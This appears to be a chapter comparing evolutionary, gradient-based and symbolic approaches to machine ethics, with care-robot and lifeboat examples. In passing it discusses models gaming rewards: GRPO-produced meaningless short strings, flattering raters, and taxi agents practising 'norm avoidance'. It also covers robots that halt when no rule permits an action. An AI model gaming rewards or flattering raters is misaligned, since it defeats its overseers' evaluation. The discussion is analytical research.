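Evolution strategies, another family of evolutionary algorithms, go back to the 1960s. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version without crossover. This version keeps one central network and makes many slightly altered copies of it. The program scores the copies and then moves the central network towards those that did well.

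If θ is the central network's list of weights, each of the N copies has the weights θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes. If Rₙ is the copy's score and α is the step size, the update is

θ ← θ + α × (1/Nσ) × Σ Rₙεₙ

The sum of the random changes, each weighted by the score it produced, estimates a gradient, which is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Here that quantity is the average score of all the networks that random changes to the central network could produce, rather than the score of the central network alone.

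Network E before its mutation, with the genome (1, 1, −0.3), shows why the average is useful. Its fitness stays at 2 for any bias above −1 and up to 0, so the slope of the fitness is zero and doesn't show which way to change the bias. Any bias above −2 and up to −1 would raise the fitness to 4.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example varies only the bias, with σ = 1 and random numbers of −1.2, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.4. The four copies have biases of −1.5, −0.7, −0.1 and 1.1, and they score 4, 2, 2 and 1. Multiplying each score by its random number and averaging gives (−4.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 + 1.4)/4 = −0.95. With a step size of 0.5, the bias moves from −0.3 to about −0.78, towards the values that score 4. The exact slope of the average score at this point is −0.91, but an estimate from only four copies will rarely be this close.

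### How evolution compares with gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the weights in small steps and needs an error that changes smoothly with them. The number of correct verdicts changes in jumps, so the designer has to replace it with a smoother measure, such as the squared difference between the network's output and the label. Evolution can use the number of correct verdicts directly. *Evolving Artificial NNs*, a review of the field, adds that evolutionary algorithms can handle problems with no explicit or exact objective.

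This could be an advantage in ethics. A panel of nurses might rate a robot's conduct over a whole day, but nobody could write down how the rating depends on each weight. Reinforcement learning can also use such a rating, but it usually varies the robot's actions, while evolution varies the network's weights.

The amount of computation per step also differs. Gradient descent runs the network forwards, then works backwards through it to find the slope for every weight. Together these take roughly as much computation as three forward runs. Evolution with a population of 30 needs 30 forward runs to score each network once. It needs less memory, because it doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. It is also easy to divide among many computers. Qiu and colleagues' program keeps only the seed of each random change, a short number from which it can regenerate the whole change.

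Large networks should be very hard for evolution to optimise. In a network with 7 billion weights, 30 random directions capture on average only about four billionths of the squared length of the gradient. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Anirudh Vemula and others in which the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of the number of weights.

Gradient descent is therefore the natural choice for labelled cases like those in the lifeboat model. The labels make it possible to calculate an error for every case, and evolved networks have mostly been no more accurate on such tasks than hand-designed ones trained by gradient descent. Evolution is more useful when the structure is unknown, or when the designer can judge only the overall result.

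Gradient descent and reinforcement learning improve one solution step by step, and can get stuck on a mediocre one when every small change makes it worse. Neuroevolution uses a population spread over many different solutions, so it is less likely to get stuck. According to the tutorial, it also produces a variety of strategies, but is generally slower than reinforcement learning when a system has to adapt in real time.

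The designer can also combine several networks instead of keeping only the best one. The network that does best in training may not do best on new cases, so *Evolving Artificial Neural Network Ensembles* describes a method that combines the outputs of the whole final population in a weighted sum. A simple majority vote shows why combining networks can help. In the care robot example, A, B and F each get a different case wrong, so a majority vote of the three gets all four cases right. The vote would not help if they all made the same mistake, as the best lifeboat networks may have done on case 14.

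### Ways of pairing evolution with a network

Howard and Muntean distinguish two ways of combining evolution with a neural network. In a supportive combination, either one is the main method and the other assists it. In a collaborative combination, both are used on the problem at the same time.

According to *Evolving Artificial NNs*, evolution can find a network's connection weights, its structure or its learning rule. The small care robot network is an example of evolving weights, and NEAT evolves both weights and structure. The tutorial's example of evolving a learning rule is a 2020 experiment by Najarro and Risi. Their network starts with random weights, and evolution finds only the rules for changing each connection as the network runs.

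A network can in turn support evolution by supplying the initial population. For example, a designer could train one network on nurses' decisions and fill the first generation with slightly altered copies of it, so that the search starts from reasonable behaviour. In the 2014 version of Howard and Muntean's design, moral rules could be included in the initial population or added later as corrections, but they were not the main structure of the algorithm.

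A network can also support evolution by doing the scoring. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a textbook chapter, recommends this where trying out strategies in the real world would be unacceptable, as with untested medical treatments. Designers first train a "predictor" on past records to estimate the outcome of an action in a given situation. They then evolve "prescriptors", networks that choose an action for each situation, and score them by the outcomes the predictor predicts. Once the best prescriptor is in use, its results provide new records and the cycle can repeat.

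The method has worked well on simple problems. In one test, the right action for each input followed a sine wave, and the evolved network had found it after 75 rounds. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, needed more than 3,000 rounds to learn a good approximation. According to the chapter, evolution needed fewer rounds because the predictor was still learning, so a prescriptor had to do well against many versions of it and could not exploit the errors of any one.

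The chapter says it is sufficient for the predictor to model statistical correlations and not the processes behind them, but in a hospital this could lead to wrong predictions. Nurses are called more often to patients who are already very ill. If the records don't show how ill each patient was, a predictor may learn that calling a nurse leads to bad outcomes, and evolution would then favour robots that do not call. Evolving against many versions of the predictor would not help if they all learned from the same records.

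In a collaborative system, each network learns during its own lifetime while evolution works across generations. The tutorial describes a network of ten units that learned to recognise handwritten digits. When it began learning from a random starting point, it confused 7, 8 and 9. Vinod Valsalam and colleagues (2007) evolved a source of artificial patterns and trained the network on these before it saw real digits. This early training gave the network a bias that helped it tell the three digits apart.

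In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) combined NEAT with reinforcement learning in a foraging task. Agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid and had to tell edible food from poisonous food by its colour. In some versions the colours changed with the seasons, with up to four seasons per episode. NEAT evolved the network's structure, its initial weights and the settings of the learning algorithm. Each agent then adjusted its weights with PPO over 1,000 practice episodes of 100 steps before the program measured its fitness.

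In each of 400 generations, the best 15 of 150 agents became parents. Their children inherited the parents' initial weights, not the weights the parents had learned. This kind of selection favours networks that learn well. A care robot bred this way might inherit an ability to pick up good habits quickly, but it would not inherit the habits its parent learned on the ward.

Combining the two methods takes a lot of computation. With 150 agents practising for 100,000 steps per generation, a single run takes 6 billion steps, and Heesom-Green and colleagues made 20 runs under each condition.

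Their results are also some evidence against the idea that NEAT adds structure only when a task needs it. When network size did not affect an agent's energy use, the networks grew over the generations in every environment, and their final size did not differ significantly between one season and four. When larger networks used more energy, four seasons led to smaller networks than one or two did. Heesom-Green and colleagues suggest that agents in the harder environment gathered too little food to support a large network. So a designer who wants a small moral network, perhaps because it would be easier to inspect, should make size part of the fitness function and not rely on NEAT's minimal starting point.

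### Evolution and large language models

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies only on fairly small networks. Tim Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method could rival reinforcement learning in games and control tasks. The networks in this work had at most a few million weights, yet the populations often had 10,000 members or more. Large language models have billions of weights, so researchers who applied evolution to them usually changed only a small part of each model. One team evolved the 325 weights of a model's last layer.

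Qiu and colleagues instead evolved all of the 0.5 to 8 billion weights in each model, using populations of just 30. The models had already learned language, and the researchers fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on a narrower task. In the main task, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

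The experiments compared evolution with PPO and GRPO, the two main reinforcement learning methods for fine-tuning language models. All methods had the same number of training evaluations. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, for four of the seven models. For GRPO, it shows the better of two settings.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
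| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven models, with an average gain of 36.4 percentage points, against 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. In most cases it matched reinforcement learning's final result with less than a fifth of the evaluations. It also used the same settings throughout, while Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run.

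These results are hard to reconcile with the expectation that searching over weights becomes hopeless as their number grows. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trained language model may have far fewer directions that matter than it has weights. They also propose that averaging over many nearby networks smooths out a jagged score. They say this second idea still needs direct evidence, and neither idea shows how far the results will extend to larger models or other tasks.

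In a second experiment, they rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, whether or not the answers were right. When trained using GRPO with a weak penalty for departing from the original model, or none, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. This never happened with the evolution strategy, even though it had no such penalty. Its rewards also varied much less between four repeated runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

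Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a trick that works only for one exact set of weights will fail in most of the altered copies, so it does little to raise the average score. If this is right, the evolution strategy protects only against tricks that small changes to the weights would break. A model that earned high moral ratings by flattering the raters might still flatter them after such changes, and the strategy would then reinforce the flattery.

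None of these experiments trained for moral behaviour. Qiu and colleagues used arithmetic and short answers, Heesom-Green and colleagues used foraging, and Nunley used escape from a predator. A program could score each of these tasks, but moral conduct has no such automatic score. Qiu and colleagues ran 1,000 updates for the short answers. If people rated 30 copies of a model on 200 moral cases each at every update, a run of that length would need 6 million ratings, more than three times the number of human annotations behind Delphi. In practice, another model would probably have to do most of the rating, and evolution would then favour whatever that model rated highly, even where the rating was wrong.

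## The case for hard computing in ethical machines

A robot that reasons from written rules needs no training, so nobody has to rate thousands of its decisions or rely on another model to rate them. Its designers have to write the rules instead. Researchers who favour symbolic methods think this is a better use of effort, because people can read the rules and argue about them before the robot meets a patient.

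Suppose a hospital's ethics committee reads the rule that a care robot must call a nurse whenever a patient refuses a life-sustaining drug. One member objects that a lucid patient has a right to refuse. The committee adds an exception for lucid patients, which the robot then follows. If the robot ran on a trained network instead, the committee could only look at its answers to sample cases and ask for more training.

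Charisi and colleagues point out that designers who use symbolic methods have to choose an ethical theory before they build the system, and that the theory then stays the same while the system is in use. This leaves time to debate the choice thoroughly, and nothing that happens on the ward can change that choice unnoticed. The designers may still leave some settings open, such as how long the robot waits before a second reminder. They know what each setting does, so they can check that it will not break a more general principle.

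Written rules also give a reason for every decision, and anyone can find a conflict between two rules. Designers can compare whole ethical theories on the same case. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, describe a program called HERA that models whom each action helps or harms and whether it uses anyone merely as a means. HERA can then choose the action with the highest total utility, as a utilitarian would, or rule out actions that break one of Kant's principles. A committee could apply both theories to a patient's refusal and see where they disagree.

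### Proofs in deontic logic

The strictest proposal comes from Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. Their robot may perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. The proof uses deontic logic, which adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where O(p) means that p ought to be the case. An action is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it. The standard version has two important axioms:

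- If O(p implies q) and O(p), then O(q).
- If O(p), then it is not the case that O(not p).

The second axiom rules out contradictory obligations.

Standard deontic logic can express that a patient ought to get her tablet, but not that a particular robot ought to see to it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a newer logic that includes agents and their actions. The designers write the ethical code as formulas in this logic, then add general truths about the world and facts about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. An automated theorem prover looks for a proof that settles whether an action is permissible. If it finds none, the robot stops and people decide.

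This makes the robot cautious when its code has a gap. If no rule applies to an action, the robot cannot prove that the action is permissible, so it does not act. A robot that avoided only what it could prove to be forbidden would act.

In Bringsjord and colleagues' example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support and could switch off the support to provide organs for five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither robot takes these actions. The researchers assume that the robots meet their obligations, and use the prover to check whether each of four codes guarantees the best outcome.

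| Code | Robot 1 and life support | Robot 2 and the painkiller | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, partial | must switch it off | no rule | no |
| Harsh, full | must switch it off | must delay it | no |
| Humane, partial | no rule | must not delay it | no |
| Humane, full | must not switch it off | must not delay it | yes |

The partial humane code is the most instructive. Everything in it is acceptable, so a committee might approve it without noticing that it has no rule about life support. The failed proof would reveal the omission.

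The example is very easy, though, because the full humane code forbids both bad actions by name, so proving that neither will happen takes little reasoning. Bringsjord and colleagues say that a real code would have to classify every relevant medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. People would have to do this classification. The researchers strongly advise against using robots for life-or-death decisions where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

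They also argue that logic suits ethics because ethicists state their theories in words and reason about them logically. This accurately describes how people defend moral claims, but Howard and Muntean are interested in how people make moral judgements, which an experienced nurse may do without being able to state a rule. So the argument supports using logic to justify decisions more than using it to make them.

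Conflicts between principles cause a deeper problem. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate it with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. He does not perform it.

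All four statements could easily be true of a real hospital. Statements 1 and 2 imply, by the first axiom, that Jones ought to tell the patient, but statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The second axiom does not allow both, so the statements lead to a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove that any action was permissible. The robot might face this problem even if it always met its own obligations, because the people around it will not always meet theirs. Some deontic logics can handle such cases, and in 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt and automate them.

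### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed the ethical governor for automated weapons. It is a separate module that checks the commands of a machine that makes its own plans. As Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, the governor intercepts each command before the weapon carries it out. If the command involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence about the situation and puts it into logical form. It then tests the command against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes the command if it would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet.

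The governor's reasoning is ad hoc rather than based on a formal logic, so unlike a theorem prover's, it does not guarantee correct conclusions. The governor also depends heavily on perception. A rule against firing on civilians can only work if the governor has a proposition such as "this person is a civilian", but a camera supplies only pixels. Arkin's team acknowledged the major assumption that a machine could accurately tell targets apart in the confusion of battle. Dennis and Slavkovik find similar assumptions throughout machine ethics, though researchers seldom state them.

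The care robot has the same problem with its exception for lucid patients. Suppose it asks a patient ten questions about the date and where she is, and counts her as lucid if she gets seven right. If she gets six right, the exception does not apply to her because of where the cut-off was set, although the committee may think its rule decided the case. Networks do not necessarily avoid this problem, since the lifeboat networks also received a ready-made flag for bribery.

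A veto works best when doing nothing is safe. A weapon can usually hold its fire, but a moving aircraft whose brakes have failed will hit something, and a governor that vetoed every option would not prevent the collision.

### Ranked policies

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes Ethan, a program they designed for unmanned aircraft in this kind of situation. Ethan normally follows plans that engineers have checked against the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan is failing, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Ethan then uses a ranking of these concerns to choose the least bad plan.

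In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail while it is lining up for take-off, and a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights line both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the airfield on the right. A higher rank means a more serious concern.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) |
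| Go straight on | manned aircraft (4) |

Ethan turns left because the most serious concern at risk on that route is less serious than the one at risk straight ahead, even though turning left puts two concerns at risk instead of one. Ethan considers the number of concerns only when two plans put equally serious ones at risk, and then prefers the plan that violates fewer of them.

The policy ignores how severely a plan would violate a concern and how likely the violation is. A one-in-a-million risk of brushing against the member of staff counts the same as near-certainty of killing him. Ethan would therefore wreck its own aircraft on the left to avoid a tiny risk to a person on the right. The designers could add degrees of risk, but they would then have to decide how much damage outweighs a given level of danger, which a simple ranking lets them avoid.

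An explicit ranking also makes mistakes easier to find. In the general version of the policy, damaging property is less serious than damaging the aircraft itself, but the runway example reverses this order. The printed code for that example also numbers the concerns in reverse, with 4 for the unmanned aircraft and 1 for the manned one. If Ethan applied the definition to those numbers, it would drive straight at the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that it turned left, so the slip is probably only in the printed code. A reader can catch it by comparing two short lists, whereas a similar mistake in a network would be spread across its weights.

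Dennis, Fisher and colleagues later proved, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The qualification matters because the researchers wrote the planner's routes and labels for the runway scenario by hand, so Ethan did not have to detect the person on the right or infer that turning towards him was dangerous.

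### The lifeboat as a set of ranked rules

The lifeboat model is simple enough to rewrite as a ranked policy. The boat again has four seats, with two people aboard and three in the water. The program first discards anything impossible. It then ranks the remaining options by these concerns, which are invented for this example:

- Rank 4: do not load the boat beyond its seats.
- Rank 3: do not throw anyone out.
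- Rank 2: do not leave a seat empty while someone is in the water.
- Rank 1: do not take payment for a seat.

The least bad option counts as right and every other possible option as wrong. Impossible options count as neutral, as they did for the networks.

| What the driver does | Ranks of concerns violated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Takes two people aboard without payment | none | right |
| Takes two people aboard for a bribe | 1 | wrong |
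| Takes one person aboard without payment | 2 | wrong |
| Does nothing | 2 | wrong |
| Throws one person out | 3 and 2 | wrong |
| Takes three people aboard | 4 | wrong |
| Takes four aboard or throws three out | impossible | neutral |

These verdicts match the labels in the network version, but the program needed no training cases and can give a reason for each verdict. The rules also work unchanged for a boat with 40 seats, while a network trained on small boats might need new examples.

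Unlike the network, which judges each case separately, the program compares options. Suppose the driver will only rescue people for money, so the choice is between a paid rescue and none. The paid rescue violates a concern of rank 1 and doing nothing violates one of rank 2, so the program chooses the paid rescue. The network learned to classify a paid rescue as wrong whatever the alternative. Anyone who agrees with the network can swap the two ranks, but will then see that the program lets two people drown to avoid a paid rescue.

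Now suppose that all four seats are taken and an exhausted child is in the water. A strong swimmer in the boat offers to change places with her. The rules were written without volunteers in mind. If the program counts every passenger who leaves the boat as thrown out, the exchange violates a concern of rank 3. Doing nothing violates no concern, because there is no empty seat. The program therefore reasons correctly from its rules and leaves the child in the water.

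The designers could redefine "throw out" as removing someone against their will. The exchange would then break no rule, but neither would doing nothing, so they would need another rule to favour the person least able to survive. They would also have to decide whether a passenger is really willing if the others have threatened him. People settle such questions with common sense, but a symbolic program has only the common sense that someone has written out for it. According to Charisi and colleagues, this severely limits how far the approach can scale, partly because a richer formal language makes reasoning slower.

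They also point out that a program can use only one clear reading of an abstract term, while people adjust the meaning to the context. Their own paper provides an example when it describes a German plan for self-driving cars under which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". They presumably mean that a car should damage property to avoid injuring someone. A program that read the phrase as giving priority to preventing property damage would do the reverse.

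The lifeboat networks would not handle the volunteer any better. The number of people aboard stays the same when the swimmer and the child change places, so the action code is 0, as it is when the driver does nothing. The networks would need a new input and new labelled cases. With the rules, the designers can at least trace the failure to the definition of "throw out" and see what to change.

### One person to rescue, then two

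The lifeboat rules also do not determine which two of the three people in the water to take, because none of the three possible pairs violates any concern. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested what a real robot does in this kind of tie. They used small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square.

Every half second, the rescuing robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger of each to itself and to the others. In the researchers' simplified illustration, danger runs from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If a person is about to walk into the hole and the robot stands still, the robot scores 0 and the person scores 10. If the robot moves into her path, they collide at low speed and both score 4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself.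 Otherwise it chooses the action that is safest for her, so here it moves into her path.

With one "person" to rescue, the robot succeeded in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs. They then added a second, at the same distance from the hole, and made 33 runs. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Number rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
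| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

In the failed run the paper describes, the rescuer could not choose between the two robots, tried to save both and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014) called this "dithering" in a blog post. The successes were largely luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the rescuer sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and went to that robot first.

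Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not be a matter of engineering convenience. But without one, the robot saved nobody in 14 of the 33 runs. If it had picked one of the two at random and kept to its choice, it would have favoured neither and would probably have saved at least one nearly every time, as it did when there was only one to save.

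The trials also show why an ethics based on consequences appeals to people who build robots. In a later Robohub post, *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield explains that a simulation can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to think how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. However, an external tracking system gave his robot everyone's position, and the hole existed only in software. The trials therefore tested how the robot chose, but not whether it could recognise a person in danger. Even so, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other attempt to give a real robot moral principles, by Anderson and Anderson, and they describe Arkin's work as based on simulation.

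### Deriving the rules from cases

Someone still has to decide what the rules and their ranks should be. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that helps ethicists do this using cases on which they agree. Each case compares two actions, scored by how far they satisfy or violate certain duties. In one case, a driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car could take control.

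| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The ethicists judge that the car should take control. GenEth therefore needs a principle that accepts the differences (0, 2, −2) and rejects their negatives, (0, −2, 2), which would favour leaving the driver in control.

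GenEth starts with a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle no longer accepts the mirror image of any case. If this also excludes a case that the principle should accept, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it.

In Anderson and Anderson's first case, a driver changes into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should not interfere, and the differences are (0, 0, 2). To reject the mirror image, (0, 0, −2), GenEth only has to require a difference of at least −1 for autonomy. This principle fails in the case of the drifting driver, because the right action has a difference of −2 for autonomy, while the wrong one passes with 2. GenEth therefore revises the principle so that an action is preferable if the difference for staying in lane is at least 1, or if the differences for lane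 and autonomy are both at least −1. The revised principle gives the right answer in both cases.

After six cases and two more duties, the principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is better at staying in lane.
- It is better at preventing collisions.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and its difference for preventing harm is at least −1.
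- Its differences for lane, autonomy, speed and preventing harm are all at least −1.

Under this principle, the car stops an ordinary speeding driver but not one rushing a passenger to hospital. It can also cite the clause behind each decision and the cases from which GenEth derived that clause.

If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicists then have to find a duty or a difference of degree that they missed, or change one of the verdicts. Howard and Muntean relabelled case 14 because their networks classified it differently. With GenEth, ethicists would have to look for a moral difference between that case and another one, and failing to find one is a better reason for changing a label. But they would only have to look if the two cases had exactly the same scores.

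Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles on 28 questions from four areas: driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether to question a patient's decision about treatment. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent, agreed with the program. But GenEth had already learned from the cases in 60 per cent of the questions, and one of the ethicists, who worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. A better measure would be how often the other four agreed with the program on new cases alone.

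The driving principle also has a gap that none of the six cases exposed. Suppose that taking control would make the car avoid a bale of hay but hit a pedestrian. Taking control is preferable under the collision clause, because "collision" here refers to damage to vehicles, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under the clause about harm to people. Under the principle, each action is therefore preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson expected that more cases would refine the principle, and this one would make GenEth qualify the collision clause. But someone has to think of the case first, which is easier after reading the five clauses.

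GenEth also depends on agreement among ethicists. Anderson and Anderson would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that choosing not to act is also a moral decision, and that people lose the benefits the machine could have brought. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* argues that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a machine will behave correctly, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

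In the GenEth test, the ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision as final. Anderson and Anderson think a machine is less likely to be given such a sensitive task. But a care robot faces a version of this question whenever a patient refuses to take a tablet, and even leaving the decision to a nurse means not accepting her refusal as final.

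## The case for combining the two

GenEth can compare two actions only after someone has scored them, and the ethical governor can protect civilians only if some other program has recognised them. Neural networks are good at producing these inputs from images and speech, but nobody can read the reasons behind their decisions. Wallach and Allen, along with many engineers, think each kind of method supplies what the other lacks. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, credits top-down methods with transparency and deductive power, and bottom-up methods with adaptability and efficient computation.

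In 2017, Charisi and colleagues knew of no working system that combined symbolic and soft methods for ethical reasoning, but they suggested three ways to divide the work:

- **By principle.** A pre-programmed policy handles decisions that could lead to someone's death, while the robot learns from its owner how to treat her autonomy.
- **By context.** The robot uses learned judgement by default, and written rules take over in contexts that the designers have specified.
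- **By stage.** The robot learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions, and a written theory then chooses among them.

The first division runs into trouble when a patient refuses a heart tablet, because the decision involves both her life and her autonomy. If the policy on death always takes over, what the robot has learned about her wishes matters only when her life is not at risk, as with vitamins. Dividing by context requires the robot to detect when it has entered a special context. If a network does this, one mistake can switch off all the rules for that context. Dividing by stage avoids both problems because every decision goes through both parts, but the theory can use only what the network has recognised.

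### A rule layer over a learned agent

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, put a trained agent of almost any kind inside a layer of rules. Their design, GRACE, makes each decision in three steps:

1. A moral module picks out the morally relevant facts, applies a written set of reasons to them, and works out which types of action are permissible.
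2. The trained agent chooses the specific action that best serves its goal within those limits.
3. A guard checks whether the action belongs to a permissible type. If it does not, the guard blocks it and the agent has to choose again.

A "moral advisor", such as a committee of experts, corrects the system after a wrong action by giving the reason it missed.

One example is an AI therapist that starts with two reasons for action, protecting private data and following the patient's stated wishes. The patient's wishes take priority over privacy. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module instructs the program to protect it, and the program does nothing. An advisor objects that the program should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module then adds reporting such risks as a third reason, which takes priority over privacy.

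Now suppose the patient also asks the program not to intervene. The reason to report the risk conflicts with the reason to follow his wishes, and neither outranks the other. The module permits both actions and leaves the choice to the trained agent. If the agent decides to report the risk by phone, the guard can block a call to any number that is not an emergency line.

The advisor corrected the first mistake by adding one readable reason, without retraining the agent. But the agent, whose reasoning nobody can read, still had to decide the hardest question in the example, whether to override the patient's wish. Jahn and colleagues see some value in this, because the agent can estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether intervening would work. A fixed ranking of reasons could not do that. The advisor could instead rank the two reasons, or the designers could send every unresolved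 conflict to a person.

GRACE still lacks a full evaluation. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how reliably the system follows its norms and how much performance it loses.

### Rules and principles in the reward

A guard can block an action but leave the agent just as likely to propose it again. Designers can instead use rules to set the agent's rewards and penalties, so that it learns to comply. In Alcaraz's design, π-NoCCHIO, a symbolic judge assesses the result of each action, and the agent learns to avoid violations while pursuing its main task.

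One of Alcaraz's examples is a rule against stopping on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception for taxis in service. The police argue that the exception should not apply on a high-speed road or when a parking space is nearby. Suppose a taxi in service stops on a high-speed road. The judge first accepts the argument about the high-speed road, because no other argument attacks it. This defeats the taxi exception, so the rule stands and the agent gets a penalty of −1. On an ordinary road with no parking nearby, the exception would hold and the agent would get no penalty.

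When two arguments attack each other, the judge uses a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking does not settle whether the rule applies, the judge drops the rule and the agent receives no penalty. Bringsjord and colleagues' robots take the opposite approach and stop when they cannot prove an action is permissible.

An agent can also learn to create the conditions that exempt it from a rule. For example, a taxi might go into service just so it can stop where it likes. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward without doing what its designers wanted.

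*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) uses a single principle instead of a list of rules. The principle is the philosopher John Rawls's maximin, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. In the paper's simulations, four agents forage for berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In one version, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

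Each RAWL·E agent has an ethics module that compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the agent acts. The module adds 0.4 to the agent's reward if the lowest well-being has risen, and subtracts 0.4 if the agent could have raised it but did not. The researchers also cut the reward for eating from 1.0 to 0.8, so that these agents would not simply earn more than the ordinary ones.

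Suppose a well-fed agent has a berry that it could throw to the worst-off agent. Its immediate rewards are:

| Action | Ordinary agent | RAWL·E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Throw it to the worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The principle therefore reverses which action brings the higher reward. The agents learned the rest from experience, including the norm that an agent with high health and a medium supply of berries throws a berry when a neighbour's well-being is low. Woodgate and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents had adopted it.

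They tested each kind of society in 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are the averages for the allotments:

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 means perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was tiny. The rise in the lowest well-being is unsurprising, since the agents' rewards depended on it. The rise in total well-being is more interesting because maximin does not aim at it. But the ordinary agents had no ethical principle, so the experiment cannot show whether maximin works better than, for example, rewarding agents for total well-being. Vishwanath and colleagues found this weakness throughout this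 kind of research.

The principle also does not forbid anything, so an agent may still neglect the worst-off if doing so brings enough reward in other ways. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that a single numerical scale allows such trade-offs and suggest also preventing unethical outcomes explicitly.

### A language model and a solver

A care robot gets much of its information in words, such as a nurse's notes or a patient's complaints. A language model can translate these into logical statements. A solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, can then reason from them.

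*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) includes the instructions for a translation of this kind. The language model Gemma-4 31B reads a passage, picks out the ethical dilemmas and describes each one in three parts for the solver Z3. For a refused heart tablet, the parts might be:

- **Facts:** the patient is lucid and refuses the tablet.
- **First duty, to protect her life:** she takes the tablet now.
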